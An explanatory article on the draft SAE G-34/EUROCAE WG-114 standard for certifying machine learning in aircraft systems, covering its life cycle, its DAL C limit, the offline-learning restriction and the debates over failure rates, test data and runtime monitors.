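# Limits and criticisms of the SAE G-34/EUROCAE WG-114 approach to certifying machine learning in aviation

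## What the draft standard covers and what it asks for

SAE G-34 and EUROCAE WG-114 are two names for one committee. SAE International, an engineering society based in the United States, and EUROCAE, a European organisation that writes standards for aviation equipment, created it in 2019. It is working out how manufacturers can get approval for aircraft and air traffic systems that contain machine learning, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of rules written by a programmer. The committee's main product is a standard that SAE numbers ARP6983 and EUROCAE numbers ED-324.

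The standard is still a draft. EUROCAE let registered non-members read it during a consultation in the summer of 2025. Otherwise, the public can learn what it contains only from the committee's presentations and from papers by engineers who sit on the committee or have tried the process. The most useful official summary is SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that describes Draft 7.

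Approval comes from regulators, chiefly the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), rather than from a standard. A standard of this kind matters because regulators can agree in advance to accept it as a way of showing compliance, as both agencies do with DO-178C, the standard for ordinary airborne software. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who all work for aerospace manufacturers, hope the new document will serve the same purpose for machine learning.

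### How ordinary aircraft software wins approval

Approval starts with hazards, before anyone writes code. Engineers take each function of the aircraft, ask what would happen if it stopped working or worked wrongly, and grade the worst credible result. The system-level standard, ARP4754A, turns that grade into a development assurance level (DAL), and, as *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes, the assignment can also take account of safeguards in the system's architecture. There are five levels:

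- **A:** failure could be catastrophic, typically the loss of the aircraft and many of the people in it.
- **B:** failure could be hazardous, with a large loss of safety margin or serious injury to a few people.
- **C:** failure could be major, with a significant loss of safety margin or a significant jump in the crew's workload.
- **D:** failure would be minor, a slight loss of margin or a little more work for the crew.
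- **E:** failure would have no effect on safety.

The level determines how much checking the developers must do, and how much of it must be done by people who did not produce the work.

*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), a worked certification example, assigns DAL D to a camera function that detects runway signs and only shows them to the pilots. A variant with more autonomy gets C, and one whose output feeds a system that controls the aircraft by itself gets B or A, even though the network could be identical in every case.

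*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through a narrower version, which looks for No Entry signs and warns the crew when the aircraft is taxiing towards one. The pilots still watch for signs themselves, so a missing alert and a malfunctioning alert both count as minor failures. That severity also sets the quantitative safety objective, the highest acceptable probability of the event, at one in a thousand per flight hour.

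If a programmer wrote the sign detector by hand under DO-178C, the team would turn the function's requirements into high-level software requirements, refine those into low-level requirements precise enough to code from, and then write the code. At level C, every piece of code must trace back to a requirement. Engineers also derive the tests from the requirements and measure whether the tests run every statement, as level C requires. A statement that no test runs points to a missing test, a missing requirement, or unnecessary code.

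Pai notes that the software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities and reserve them for hardware, so nobody in this process estimates how often the software will fail. Software instead gets process-based assurance, in which developers carry out prescribed activities that should find and correct their errors, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm.

### Where a trained network breaks the chain

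The committee first asked whether machine learning could fit into this scheme. Its 61-page Statement of Concerns, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), reviews the existing standards against how engineers develop machine learning. The August 2025 slides reduce the problem to three gaps.

The existing standards assume that engineers derive a system's behaviour from written knowledge, such as requirements and models. With a trained network, nobody writes down that a No Entry sign has a white bar on a red background. Developers supply labelled pictures, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers) until the outputs match the labels.

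An auditor also cannot follow a long list of weights the way they can follow a routine line by line in conventional software, which people design for others to inspect.

The remaining gap is traceability. The code that runs a network is mostly multiplication and addition, and would look much the same if the network recognised birds instead of signs. No single weight implements "detect the sign from 85 metres" either, so that requirement can't be traced to a specific line of code or weight.

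Developers could also meet the old coverage target for a neural network and learn almost nothing from doing so. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every neuron takes part to some degree in every calculation, so a single test case, such as one photograph, can produce 100% coverage.

### The proposed life cycle

The committee adds a new layer between existing standards, which it leaves largely unchanged. ARP4754 still governs the system, while DO-178C and DO-254 still govern the individual software and hardware items, respectively. The new layer covers what the draft calls the machine learning constituent (MLC), which consists of one or more trained models and the data processing needed to run them. Engineers assure the MLC as a single unit.

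The development process forms a W when drawn as a diagram. The first V runs down from requirements to training the model, then up to verifying the trained model. The second runs down to implementing the model on the aircraft's computer, then up to verifying it there.

**System requirements.** Engineers assess hazards as before, then decide what belongs inside the MLC. In Pai's example, the MLC contains the network, the software that prepares the camera images, and a confirmation step that reports a sign only if enough images in a run of 12 contain a detection. An earlier version of the design put this step in the braking controller, but Pai moves it into the MLC because it is inseparable from detecting signs.

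The requirements are based on the aircraft's braking and the pilot's reaction time. At 30 knots, a pilot who reacts in 3 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 66 metres to stop. Pai's design requires detection from at most 85 metres, which leaves little more than a second to see the sign and confirm it.

**Operational design domain.** Next the developers define the operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions and inputs in which the model should work. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (Belcaid, Bonnafous et al., 2024) follows an interim version of the draft for a ground camera that spots intruding drones, and defines the ODD at two levels. The system-level version covers the type of drone, the surroundings, the light and the hours between 6 am and 10 pm. The version for the MLC translates these into properties of an image, such as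 the object's size in pixels, its position in the frame and the mean brightness. A runway sign detector would likewise need conditions such as dusk and rain translated into brightness and contrast.

The developers must also specify which rare conditions they want to include and which they want to rule out. Belcaid and colleagues had trouble with distant aeroplanes, which can look like small drones. They suggest prohibiting installation of the system near airports, which would make such sightings rare enough without changing the model.

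**Data requirements and datasets.** Developers use the ODD to decide what data to collect. They divide the data into a training set, a validation set for tuning the model, and a test set that they keep out of training. In the drone project, about 70% of the objects in the original images were in a narrow area at the centre of the frame, although the ODD called for an even spread. The team generated new images with the drones in different positions and with other variations, which more than tripled the number of images. It is harder to establish that a dataset is complete enough for flight.

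During training, the developers choose the model's architecture, fit its weights and optimise the result. They finish with a fixed model and a record of how they produced it.

**Model verification.** Here the requirements look different from those of ordinary software. Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, applied the process at DAL C to a network that estimates a helicopter's weight at take-off from 14 flight parameters. They could not specify the right output for each input, since no known formula connects the two. So they specified statistics:

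- The average error on the test set must stay below 3% of the helicopter's maximum take-off weight.
- With at least 99% probability, the average error over the whole ODD must lie within 5% of the figure measured on the test set. That puts the upper limit at 3.15% of maximum weight.
- A change in the last digit of the inputs must barely move the output.
- No intermediate calculation may overflow its permitted range.

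For the sign detector, the equivalent of the average error would be a limit on how often the network misses a sign in a single image. Pai describes how to derive that limit from the safety objective.

Developers train a model on powerful machines, using software unsuited to an aircraft, and then have to rebuild it for a small certified computer. The rebuilt model may give slightly different answers, so the draft requires an unambiguous model description, independent of the training software, to link the two Vs of model development and implementation. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) sets out how exact that description needs to be.

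The reasoning is easiest to see with the largest error on the test data. Let *R* be the largest error that the requirements allow, *E* the trained model's largest error, and *d* the largest difference between the outputs of the trained and deployed models. The deployed model's error cannot exceed *E* + *d*, so it meets the requirement if *d* is no greater than *R* − *E*. This permitted difference shrinks as *E* approaches *R*, and is zero when they are equal.

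An exact copy requires more than the right formulas, because computers round after each operation, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a different result. Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail: the mathematics, the number format, the order of every operation, and how the processor and compiler carry the operations out, which is the only level that ensures identical output.

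The team still chose identical output for the weight estimator. They also replaced some of the network's standard functions with simple limiters, because exponentials were slow to compute and another function had no upper bound. They stored the network's weights separately from the program, which lets them retrain the model without changing the certified code.

**Integration.** The item then goes through DO-178C or DO-254 and is integrated into the system. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that engineers can assess the fidelity of the copy only once the items are together in their wider system or software setting. The connection with DO-178C is also less settled than the diagram suggests. The weight-estimator team found it unclear how the MLC's requirements should relate to the high-level requirements that DO-178C starts from. Valot and colleagues proposed treating the two as the same, which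 is a sensible reading but their own rather than the draft standard's.

### What Issue 1 leaves out

According to the slides on Draft 7, Issue 1 applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic systems on the ground. It covers only supervised offline learning. Supervised means that the model learns from examples labeled with the right answers, and offline means that training ends before approval and the model then stays fixed. Issue 1 excludes online learning, in which the model keeps changing in service.

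The draft standard excludes unsupervised learning, which learns without being given right answers, and this is awkward for the weight estimator. The estimator comes with a second model that recognises inputs unlike those in the training data. Valot and colleagues note that this second model is unsupervised and so falls outside the standard.

The draft standard covers airborne systems only up to DAL C. If the hazard assessment gives level A or B, the manufacturer cannot use the document at all. A sign detector that alerts the pilots could qualify, but not one that steers the aircraft at level A or B. For ground systems, the limit is assurance level (AL) 3, on a scale where 1 is the strictest and 3 corresponds to DAL C, or software assurance level (SWAL) 2, the second strictest of four. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee had not agreed on guidance for A or B, and whether the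 standard should stop at C is disputed.

Information security and human factors are also out of scope, though subgroups are preparing separate reports on both. The committee intends Issue 2 to cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. EASA publishes guidance for early applicants in its concept papers, and a version it released for comment (EASA, 2026) already covers reinforcement learning and operations with no human present.

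### Timetable

The publication date has slipped repeatedly. In 2024 Belcaid and colleagues expected a first public version in the second quarter of 2025. But SAE's first ballot ended on 7 April 2025 with about 1,800 comments to resolve. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened the draft to wider comment on 1 August, and the slides from that month give June 2026 as the publication target.

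By April 2026 the target was the third quarter, according to EUROCAE's *Broadcast #24* (2026), which also reported that the group had resolved all comments from members who had withheld agreement. In late October EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, due on 31 December 2026. No publication announcement appears to have followed by early December.

EASA is also writing its own rules. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, sets out general requirements for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that the agency had not yet responded to the public comments. The committee wants EASA to recognise ED-324 as an Acceptable Means of Compliance, which would make the standard one accepted way to meet the requirements EASA sets.

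## Whether a controlled process can show that a network is safe

The aviation industry has trusted software for decades without measuring how often it fails. The committee argues that the industry can trust a machine learning constituent in much the same way, provided that developers follow a strict process and the constituent is not used where its failure would be too dangerous.

SAE International and EUROCAE combine several safeguards in the August 2025 slides on Draft 7. The hazard assessment determines how much work developers must do and what evidence they must produce, so effort goes where a failure would do the most harm. The committee presents the cap at DAL C as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. The ban on online learning means that the model in the aircraft is the one engineers tested. Everything outside the MLC stays under standards that engineers and regulators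 already know.

The safeguards are more convincing together than separately. Machine learning projects have many ordinary mistakes, such as mislabelled pictures, test images that leak into the training set, or a deployed copy that rounds numbers differently from the original. Independent checks are good at finding these. If they miss something, the damage should be limited, because the hazard assessment has already ruled out any function whose failure could bring down the aircraft.

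On one slide, the committee also treats a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified, although a qualified model may still have open problem reports (formal records of known defects). The same slide equates safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". These ideas are compatible only if "correct" means that the model meets its requirements, and the requirements tolerate some errors. For example, the helicopter weight estimator's accuracy requirements limit only its average error, so the model can count as correct even if its estimate is 15% out on one take-off. In conventional software, an error that large would normally breach a requirement, and somebody would have to find the bug.

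### Errors without a mistake behind them

A rigorous process works for ordinary code because a wrong output usually comes from someone's mistake, such as a misread requirement or a forgotten case, which a reviewer or a test can expose. The main objection to the committee's approach is that a network can give wrong answers even when nobody has made a mistake.

In the FAA-funded study *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) examine a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. A network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the line and at what angle it is pointing. They note that such a network could always misjudge a normal image that is unlike those it was trained on. They call this "acceptable" behaviour for a model, and not necessarily a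 failure, although it can steer the aircraft off course.

The network they use comes from earlier research, and its test results illustrate the problem. Its developers trained it on about 179,000 simulated images, split almost equally between morning, afternoon, overcast and night. On new images, its combined error score was between 2.7 and 3.7 in the three daytime conditions but 15.7 at night, even though night images made up about a quarter of the training set. A network trained only on night images did even worse on them, scoring 21.6.

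A good process would catch a difference this large, and the developers could respond by collecting more night images or restricting the system to daytime. But the network would still have some errors, and the developers would have no way to trace each one to a mistake and remove it.

The FAA has a related worry about the committee's draft. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency is concerned about its emphasis on development processes, as opposed to evaluation of the model that developers finally deploy. The FAA wants applicants to write requirements about the model itself and show that the deployed system meets them. It has listed six characteristics for this purpose:

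- how closely the outputs match the expected outputs in the data
- how the model behaves inside and outside its ODD
- its expected error in use
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- how far an output moves when an input changes slightly
- whether the data covers the whole range of valid inputs

The disagreement over process versus product is narrower than it sounds, because the weight-estimator team followed the committee's process and their requirements covered expected error, confidence and sensitivity to small changes. It is harder to decide how much of this evidence is enough. In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) set out for NASA what evidence is relevant and necessary for certifying a fixed network, but they expressly leave aside how much would be sufficient at a given level of criticality.

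### Whether a model has a failure rate

Some errors may always remain, and people working on the standard have disagreed about whether it makes sense to ask how often those errors will occur.

Pai (2023), in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, described the topic as already controversial in the committee's discussions, with opinion split as it is over conventional software. In its proposed guidance at the time, EASA accepted that machine learning models have failure modes and failure rates, which Pai thought contradicted the agency's position that software has neither. The contradiction was relevant to the committee's draft because EASA took part in the work and the committee aimed, to some extent, to align the draft with EASA's guidance.

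The case against failure rates for software starts from how software differs from hardware. A bearing wears out at an unpredictable time, so engineers can sensibly give it a failure rate. A program doesn't wear out, and it always produces the same output from the same input and state, so a fault is either present or absent. A network whose weights no longer change is deterministic in the same way.

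The argument for assigning a failure probability to a deterministic model is that its inputs vary. Let *F* be the set of inputs for which the model's answer is unacceptable, and let *p* be the probability distribution of the inputs it receives in service. The probability of failure per input is then the probability that an input drawn from *p* is in *F*.

Suppose a network makes errors on 1 image in 10,000 by day and 1 in 100 at night. An airline that does a tenth of its landings at night would see errors in about 0.11% of images. A cargo operator that lands only at night would see them in 1%, about nine times as many, with the same network. The failure rate depends on the conditions of use as well as the model, so a rate measured in one operation may be badly wrong for another.

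By this reasoning, an ordinary program with a bug has a failure probability too, because only certain inputs trigger the bug. Pai therefore seems right that EASA could not defend the distinction on logic alone, but there is a practical reason for it. Programmers try to make *F* empty by fixing each fault they find, and the faults that remain are usually too rare and too poorly understood to measure. Developers of a network know that *F* is not empty, and can use test data to estimate the probability that an input falls in it. Pai's later runway-sign calculation depends on such an estimate.

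### Arguing about the finished product

The FAA and NASA have been developing an alternative to prescribed activities called Overarching Properties. An applicant would have to argue, with evidence, that the product has three properties:

- **Intent:** the requirements correctly and completely capture what the people commissioning the product want.
- **Correctness:** the product meets those requirements under foreseeable operating conditions.
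- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable impact.

GE Research tried this for the FAA on a DAL D system, a backup power supply for a flight recorder, with two networks that estimate the battery's charge and long-term health. *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023) concludes that traditional process-based approaches are "not sufficient" for machine learning, and breaks each property down into premises that need their own evidence.

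One premise for intent is that the training data contains no malicious samples, since a network could pass its final tests and still contain planted behaviour. A premise for correctness is that the data used in those tests properly represents the operating conditions.

Innocuity was the most awkward property. In conventional code, engineers can find a routine that no requirement calls for and ask what harm it could do, but they can't pick out the equivalent part of a network. GE's engineers instead proposed listing every way the network could contribute to a hazard, then showing that a requirement deals with each one.

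They called the approach a promising alternative to certifying machine learning under DO-178C. But they admitted that the premise about the test data may be impossible to guarantee when operating conditions vary continuously, as most do. Their method still relied on DO-178C to decide which objectives apply.

The 2026 runway study tested the approach more severely by assuming DAL A. When the network misjudges a normal image, it has only its training to check the answer against, so a requirement on the network alone cannot catch the error. Paul and colleagues therefore allowed other parts of the aircraft to handle such errors. Their design has three cameras, each with its own network, and a flight management system that must announce a failure if all three disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

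They offer this only as a simple illustration. If the networks all give the same wrong answer, the comparison does not detect the error. That could easily happen at night if all three were trained on the same images.

They concluded that the approach is promising but needs much more work. They still don't know how to quantify a model's failure probability as engineers do for a sensor, or how to test efficiently whether a dataset is representative. They also concede that it is hard to prove that a list of possible failures is complete.

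So Overarching Properties do not remove the problem of unexplained errors. Their advantage is that applicants must state the doubtful premises openly, where a regulator can challenge them. Their disadvantage is that the arguments are less uniform. Späth, Varchev and colleagues (2025), in *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification*, compared arguments of this kind for three machine learning systems and found some similarities, but the strategies differed with the technology and its use. An auditor therefore has to judge the quality of each new argument, instead of checking for the same objectives every time as under a process standard.

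### Whether the existing standards already suffice

Some engineers think low-criticality systems need neither a new standard nor a new kind of argument. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) reviewed the DO-178C objectives for DAL D and concluded that a fixed network can meet all of them.

The method depends on treating training as part of system development. Engineers hand the trained model to the software team, who use it as the low-level requirements for the code. Nobody can trace these requirements to anything, because they are a large set of weights. At level D, however, DO-178C does not require structural coverage, and its objectives for low-level requirements do not apply. The team must still test the code against high-level requirements written in ordinary language, which works for a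 network much as it does for any other program.

This is a fair reading of the standards, but it avoids the difficult problems only because level D doesn't require anyone to solve them. It provides little evidence of how safe the network is. But regulators accept the same limited evidence for handwritten code when a failure would be minor, so it isn't clear why a network should need more.

The FAA has approved something close to this. Collins Aerospace built a small DAL D network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the company and the FAA agreed on how to show compliance within the existing framework. The agreement followed a Collins paper describing the network's ODD, training data and process, and test results. The existing rules were therefore enough when supplemented with machine learning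 evidence.

Level C is harder, because the objectives that Dmitriev's team avoided now apply. The DAL C version of the *Runway Sign Classifier* uses two networks, each treated as DAL D, and a monitor that compares their outputs. Different people built the networks, in different programming languages, and trained them on images from different flight simulators. The monitor blocks the output if the networks classify the sign differently or if the boxes they draw around it overlap by less than 32% of the total area the two boxes cover.

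The team directly met 14 of the 23 objectives they analysed and covered another 4 by testing the model instead of the final code. They justified the remaining 5, including traceability and test coverage, only by pointing to the two-network design.

Those five justifications assume that the networks will rarely make the same mistake, and the experiment does not measure how often they do. The team chose the 32% threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. Both sets of training images had to meet the same data requirements, covering three airports and four times of day: dawn, morning, afternoon and dusk. Any condition not on that list, such as full darkness, would be missing from both networks' training.

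EASA may not accept the arrangement either. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency allows no reduction in assurance level simply because a machine learning component is part of a larger system. Manufacturers would have to persuade it that using two dissimilar networks justifies a reduction.

### The argument over the cap

The cap at DAL C reflects how much more the higher levels demand. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) gives the accepted failure rates as 1 in 100,000 flight hours at level C, 1 in 10 million at B and 1 in a billion at A. A network would therefore have to be shown to fail 100 times less often at level B than at C, and 10,000 times less often at A, although nobody has settled what evidence would be enough even at level C.

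EASA is taking the same approach to its first approvals, and the FAA wants to start with low-criticality uses and expand as experience grows. This makes the cap easy to defend as a starting point.

Issue 1's limits exclude some of the uses that could be most beneficial. Paul and colleagues cite Helios Airways Flight 522, whose pilots became incapacitated in 2005, as a reason for developing their runway system. A system that lands an aircraft in such an emergency would need level A almost by definition. Issue 1 would not help its developers, who would have to negotiate with the regulator case by case.

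The cap also protects people only if the hazard assessment is right. In Pai's example, failure of the No Entry warning is minor because the pilots are looking for signs themselves. After years of reliable warnings, they might look less carefully, and a missed warning would then be more dangerous than the assessment assumed. Such overtrust is a familiar problem with automation, but human factors are outside the scope of Issue 1.

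### Why the model must stop learning

All the evidence described so far applies to one version of a network. If the weights change, the old test results no longer apply to the model on the aircraft. The new version may well be better, but somebody has to show that it is. With online learning, they would have to do so after every update, and each aircraft in a fleet could soon be flying with its own version.

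The FAA sets the same limit. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that its 2024 roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt, and limits initial approvals to fixed models. *Formal and Practical Elements* (2023) recounts that the agency had already worked on the terminology in a 2016 report on verifying adaptive systems.

Developers can train a reinforcement learning model in a simulator and freeze it before anyone flies with it, so the objection about changing versions does not apply, although people often associate the technique with systems that adapt in service. The model's outputs are hard to check because there are no labelled right answers to compare them with. The committee has left the technique to Issue 2.

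The best case for online learning comes from flight control, because a pilot can't wait for engineers to retrain and re-approve a network after a control surface fails. Dmitriev and colleagues, who exclude adaptive systems from their analysis, mention NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System. NASA tested it on a modified F-15, where it adapted to a simulated failure of one of the tail control surfaces.

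A more common complaint is that approved models will improve too slowly. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* makes this criticism mainly of EASA's W-shaped process, which ends with testing and has no phase for operation. It finds that the life cycle in an early draft of the committee's standard also stops at release. It repeats another criticism of EASA's guidance, that developers can check some objectives only by experiment and others not at all.

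As a remedy, it proposes monitoring models in service and sending the data back to the developers, who would improve the models quickly in simulators and submit only mature versions for certification. Networks would still be frozen during operation, and installing an update could take weeks or years if it had to wait for scheduled maintenance.

Agogino and colleagues describe much the same solution, in which developers retrain offline on data from service and replace one fixed model with another. This suits gradual changes, such as a new type of runway sign, but does not help the damaged aircraft.

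For that case, engineers can let the learning system act within limits and back it up with a conventional controller, an approach known as run-time assurance. A monitor watches the aircraft's behaviour and switches to the backup if the learning system brings the aircraft too close to an unsafe state. The safety case then depends on the monitor, the switch and the backup, all of which engineers can assure by existing methods.

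The approach works only if the backup can do the job. A conventional controller designed for an intact aircraft may be useless after the tail fails, which is when the pilot would need the learning controller most. Camera systems have a similar problem, since developers often choose a network when they have no conventional program that can recognise the same things.

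## Whether test data can stand for flight conditions

An error rate estimated from test images is reliable only to the extent that those images resemble what the aircraft's camera will capture in flight.

In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem for a camera function that finds the runway during landing, following their reading of the committee's draft. They wanted the dataset to be complete, meaning that it covers the whole operational design domain (ODD), and representative, meaning that it spans the full range of every ODD parameter and that values occur as often as the ODD specifies.

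Six numbers describe the aircraft's position and orientation: its distance from the runway, two angles that place it relative to the ideal approach, and its roll, pitch and yaw. The team generated images with all six within set limits, then compared features of the training and test images, such as where the runway appeared and how much of the picture it filled. The comparison showed that few images had the runway filling a large part of the frame, as it does when the aircraft is close.

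Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) later found a different problem in the same public dataset. They report in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that about 36% of the dataset's 12,212 training images were outside the six limits.

Completeness and representativeness can also conflict. If 1 landing in 1,000 happens in heavy snow, a representative set of 10,000 images has about ten with snow, which is too few to train on or to measure an error rate. Adding 1,000 more snow images would fix that but make snow far too common in the set. *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024) describes this trade-off as unavoidable. MLEAP was a two-year project on approving machine learning, which Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out for EASA. Developers who know how common each condition is can reduce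 the conflict by measuring the error rate separately in each one and weighting the results by frequency.

### Too many combinations

If the developers of the runway detector divided each of the six parameters into ten bands, there would be a million combinations, and the 12,212 training images could cover at most 1.2% of them. Adding four times of day and five kinds of weather would raise the total to 20 million, not counting differences between runways.

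Checking each parameter separately is much easier, and it is all that the definition of representativeness used by Cappi and colleagues requires, but it can miss large gaps. For example, half of all landings in an ODD might be at dusk and half on wet runways. If every dusk image shows a dry runway and every daytime image shows a wet one, the dataset passes both checks without a single image of a wet runway at dusk. Checking the six parameters in pairs would catch such gaps and involves only 1,500 combinations of bands, although it could still miss gaps that involve three parameters.

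Counting methods cannot cover a condition that nobody listed. Cappi and colleagues cite the dark marks that tyres leave on runways. People use these marks to recognise a runway, perhaps without realising it, and a network might learn to do the same. If the ODD doesn't mention tyre marks, the dataset could satisfy every requirement without including a freshly resurfaced runway, which would have none. Cappi and colleagues suggest using explanation methods to identify the features a network relies on, which could reveal the problem if someone recognises the feature and sees why it matters.

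The MLEAP team looked for tools that could measure completeness and representativeness directly. They identified more than fifteen factors that affect these properties and tried methods on aviation tasks including damage inspection and collision avoidance. No method could isolate even a few of the factors, and all of them needed experts to interpret the results. Galibert and colleagues explain that an objective measurement would require knowing the exact extent and distribution of what the data is supposed to represent. Developers rarely know this, and it is hard to see how they could for a task like recognising runways.

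The MLEAP project tested these methods against EASA's guidance rather than the committee's draft, though both documents call for complete and representative data. EASA said in its 2024 guidance that it would draw on MLEAP and the committee's work to fill in its proposed means of compliance.

### From a safety objective to a number of images

If the data is representative, developers can calculate how much of it they need. Pai does this for the No Entry sign detector. The safety assessment limits the probability that the detector misses a sign to 2×10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. The confirmation step requires a detection in at least 6 of the 12 images, so the detector misses the sign when the network fails on 7 or more.

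If the network misses the sign in each image with probability *p*, independently of the other images, the binomial formula gives the probability of missing it altogether:

P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 7 to 12

Here C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. With *p* = 0.1, the result is about 5×10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit. A network that fails on one image in ten can therefore meet the limit, because the confirmation step combines results from 12 images. The detector reaches the limit when *p* is about 0.124.

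The developers can't observe *p* directly, only the share of test images on which the network fails. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality to decide how many images they need. It guarantees that the measured rate is within ε of the true rate, except with probability δ, if the number of independent test images η satisfies:

η ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai sets ε at 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ at 0.001. The formula then requires 26,393 independent images from a representative distribution. If the network misses the sign in 10% of them, the developers can be very confident that its true miss rate is no more than 11.2%. At that rate, the binomial formula gives about 1×10⁻⁴, which is half the limit.

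Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution, so it tends to require more data than necessary. Pai suggests that a normal approximation could reduce the number, which comes to roughly 6,800 with the same settings. However, Pai concedes that the requirements are too optimistic because they ignore false detections in individual images.

If developers keep adjusting a network until it passes a test on the same images, those images have in effect become training data. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) warn that testing several models on one test set can invalidate the guarantee based on that set unless developers carefully control the testing.

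Researchers have also devised upper bounds on the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a model's error on its training data and its generalisation error. These bounds take account of the model's complexity and how it learned. The MLEAP team found that they can be precise for moderately sized networks but are inconclusive for deep ones, which developers generally use for camera images. The team recommends supplementing the bounds with statistical tests, simulations and analysis of the remaining errors.

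### When all 12 images fail together

The binomial calculation assumes that misses in different images are independent. But the 12 images show the same sign, in the same light, within about a second. Fog that hides the sign in one image probably hides it in the others.

The following calculation of the effect is not Pai's. In the extreme case, the network either detects the sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12. The confirmation step then doesn't help, and the probability of missing the sign is 0.1, the same as for a single image. That is about 2,000 times the binomial result and 500 times the limit.

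A much milder case also exceeds the limit. Suppose misses are independent in ordinary conditions, but in 1 taxi operation in 1,000 the fog is so thick that the network misses the sign in every image. The average miss rate per image rises only from 10% to 10.09%, so the network would still seem acceptable on a test of 26,393 images, only about 26 of which would show such fog. But the probability of missing a sign rises to about 1×10⁻³, five times the limit. Fog also makes the sign harder to see for the pilots, who are the main safeguard.

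Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent and offers two defences. The first is that the requirements meet the safety objective "by construction", since they follow mathematically from it. This defence is weak because the derivation assumes independence. The second is that the binomial model is used only to set the requirements, and developers must verify the finished detector on realistic, correlated image sequences. This answer is much better because one of the requirements is the original limit of 2×10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, which a test of whole sequences can check without assuming anything about individual images.

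However, the developers would then have to count encounters with signs instead of images. If a system fails with probability *p* per trial, the probability that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*, so that many trials without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*. The sign detector would need 15,000 encounters without a missed sign, or almost 24,000 if it missed one.

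Developers can easily overestimate how many independent trials they have. Belcaid and colleagues point out that several images of the same drone intrusion are not independent. Dario and colleagues put all the images of each runway in either the training set or the validation set, because they were too similar to divide between the two. Their main test set has 2,212 images of only 79 runways.

Testing alone cannot support the higher assurance levels. By the same rule, and with the failure rates usually associated with each level, a manufacturer would need about 300,000 failure-free flight hours at level C, 30 million at level B and 3 billion at level A. Simulators can produce hours much faster than aircraft, but somebody has to show that the simulated images are close enough to real ones. Cappi and colleagues left that task to future work.

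### When conditions change

Developers can recalculate an error rate when the mix of known conditions changes, as with the cargo operator that lands only at night, but not when something new appears. Suppose a network misses a sign in 10% of test images, and 5% of the images it receives in service show something absent from the test, such as a new design of sign. If it performs as before on the rest, its overall miss rate could be from 9.5% to 14.5%, depending on how many of the new images it misses a sign in. The upper figure is above the sign detector's 12.4% limit. Testing more images of the old kind would give developers a more precise estimate of the 10% rate, but no information about how the network handles the new kind.

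Distribution shift can occur when the same scene looks different, for example because the camera lens has become scratched, or when the scene contains something new. Pai notes that the miss rate may drift over time, so developers should consider how long the distribution of inputs is likely to stay stable.

According to Cima and colleagues, "an essential prerequisite" for any performance guarantee is that the inputs in service fit the distribution that developers planned for. To check this during flight, engineers can add a runtime monitor that scores how unusual each input looks and triggers a fallback if the score exceeds a threshold. For the sign detector, the fallback might be to tell the pilots that the warning is unavailable. A stricter threshold lets fewer errors through but rejects many images that the network would have judged correctly.

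Dario and colleagues measured this trade-off on the runway images. They trained a small detection network and added three monitors:

- **ODD monitor:** checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the six limits.
- **OOD monitor:** checks whether the image's brightness, saturation, edges and visual complexity are within the range seen in training.
- **Model monitor:** checks whether values inside the network resemble those that accompanied correct detections in training.

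The first two numerical columns below come from their results, as percentages of all test images. The last follows from them by simple arithmetic.

| Monitors in use | Errors let through | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

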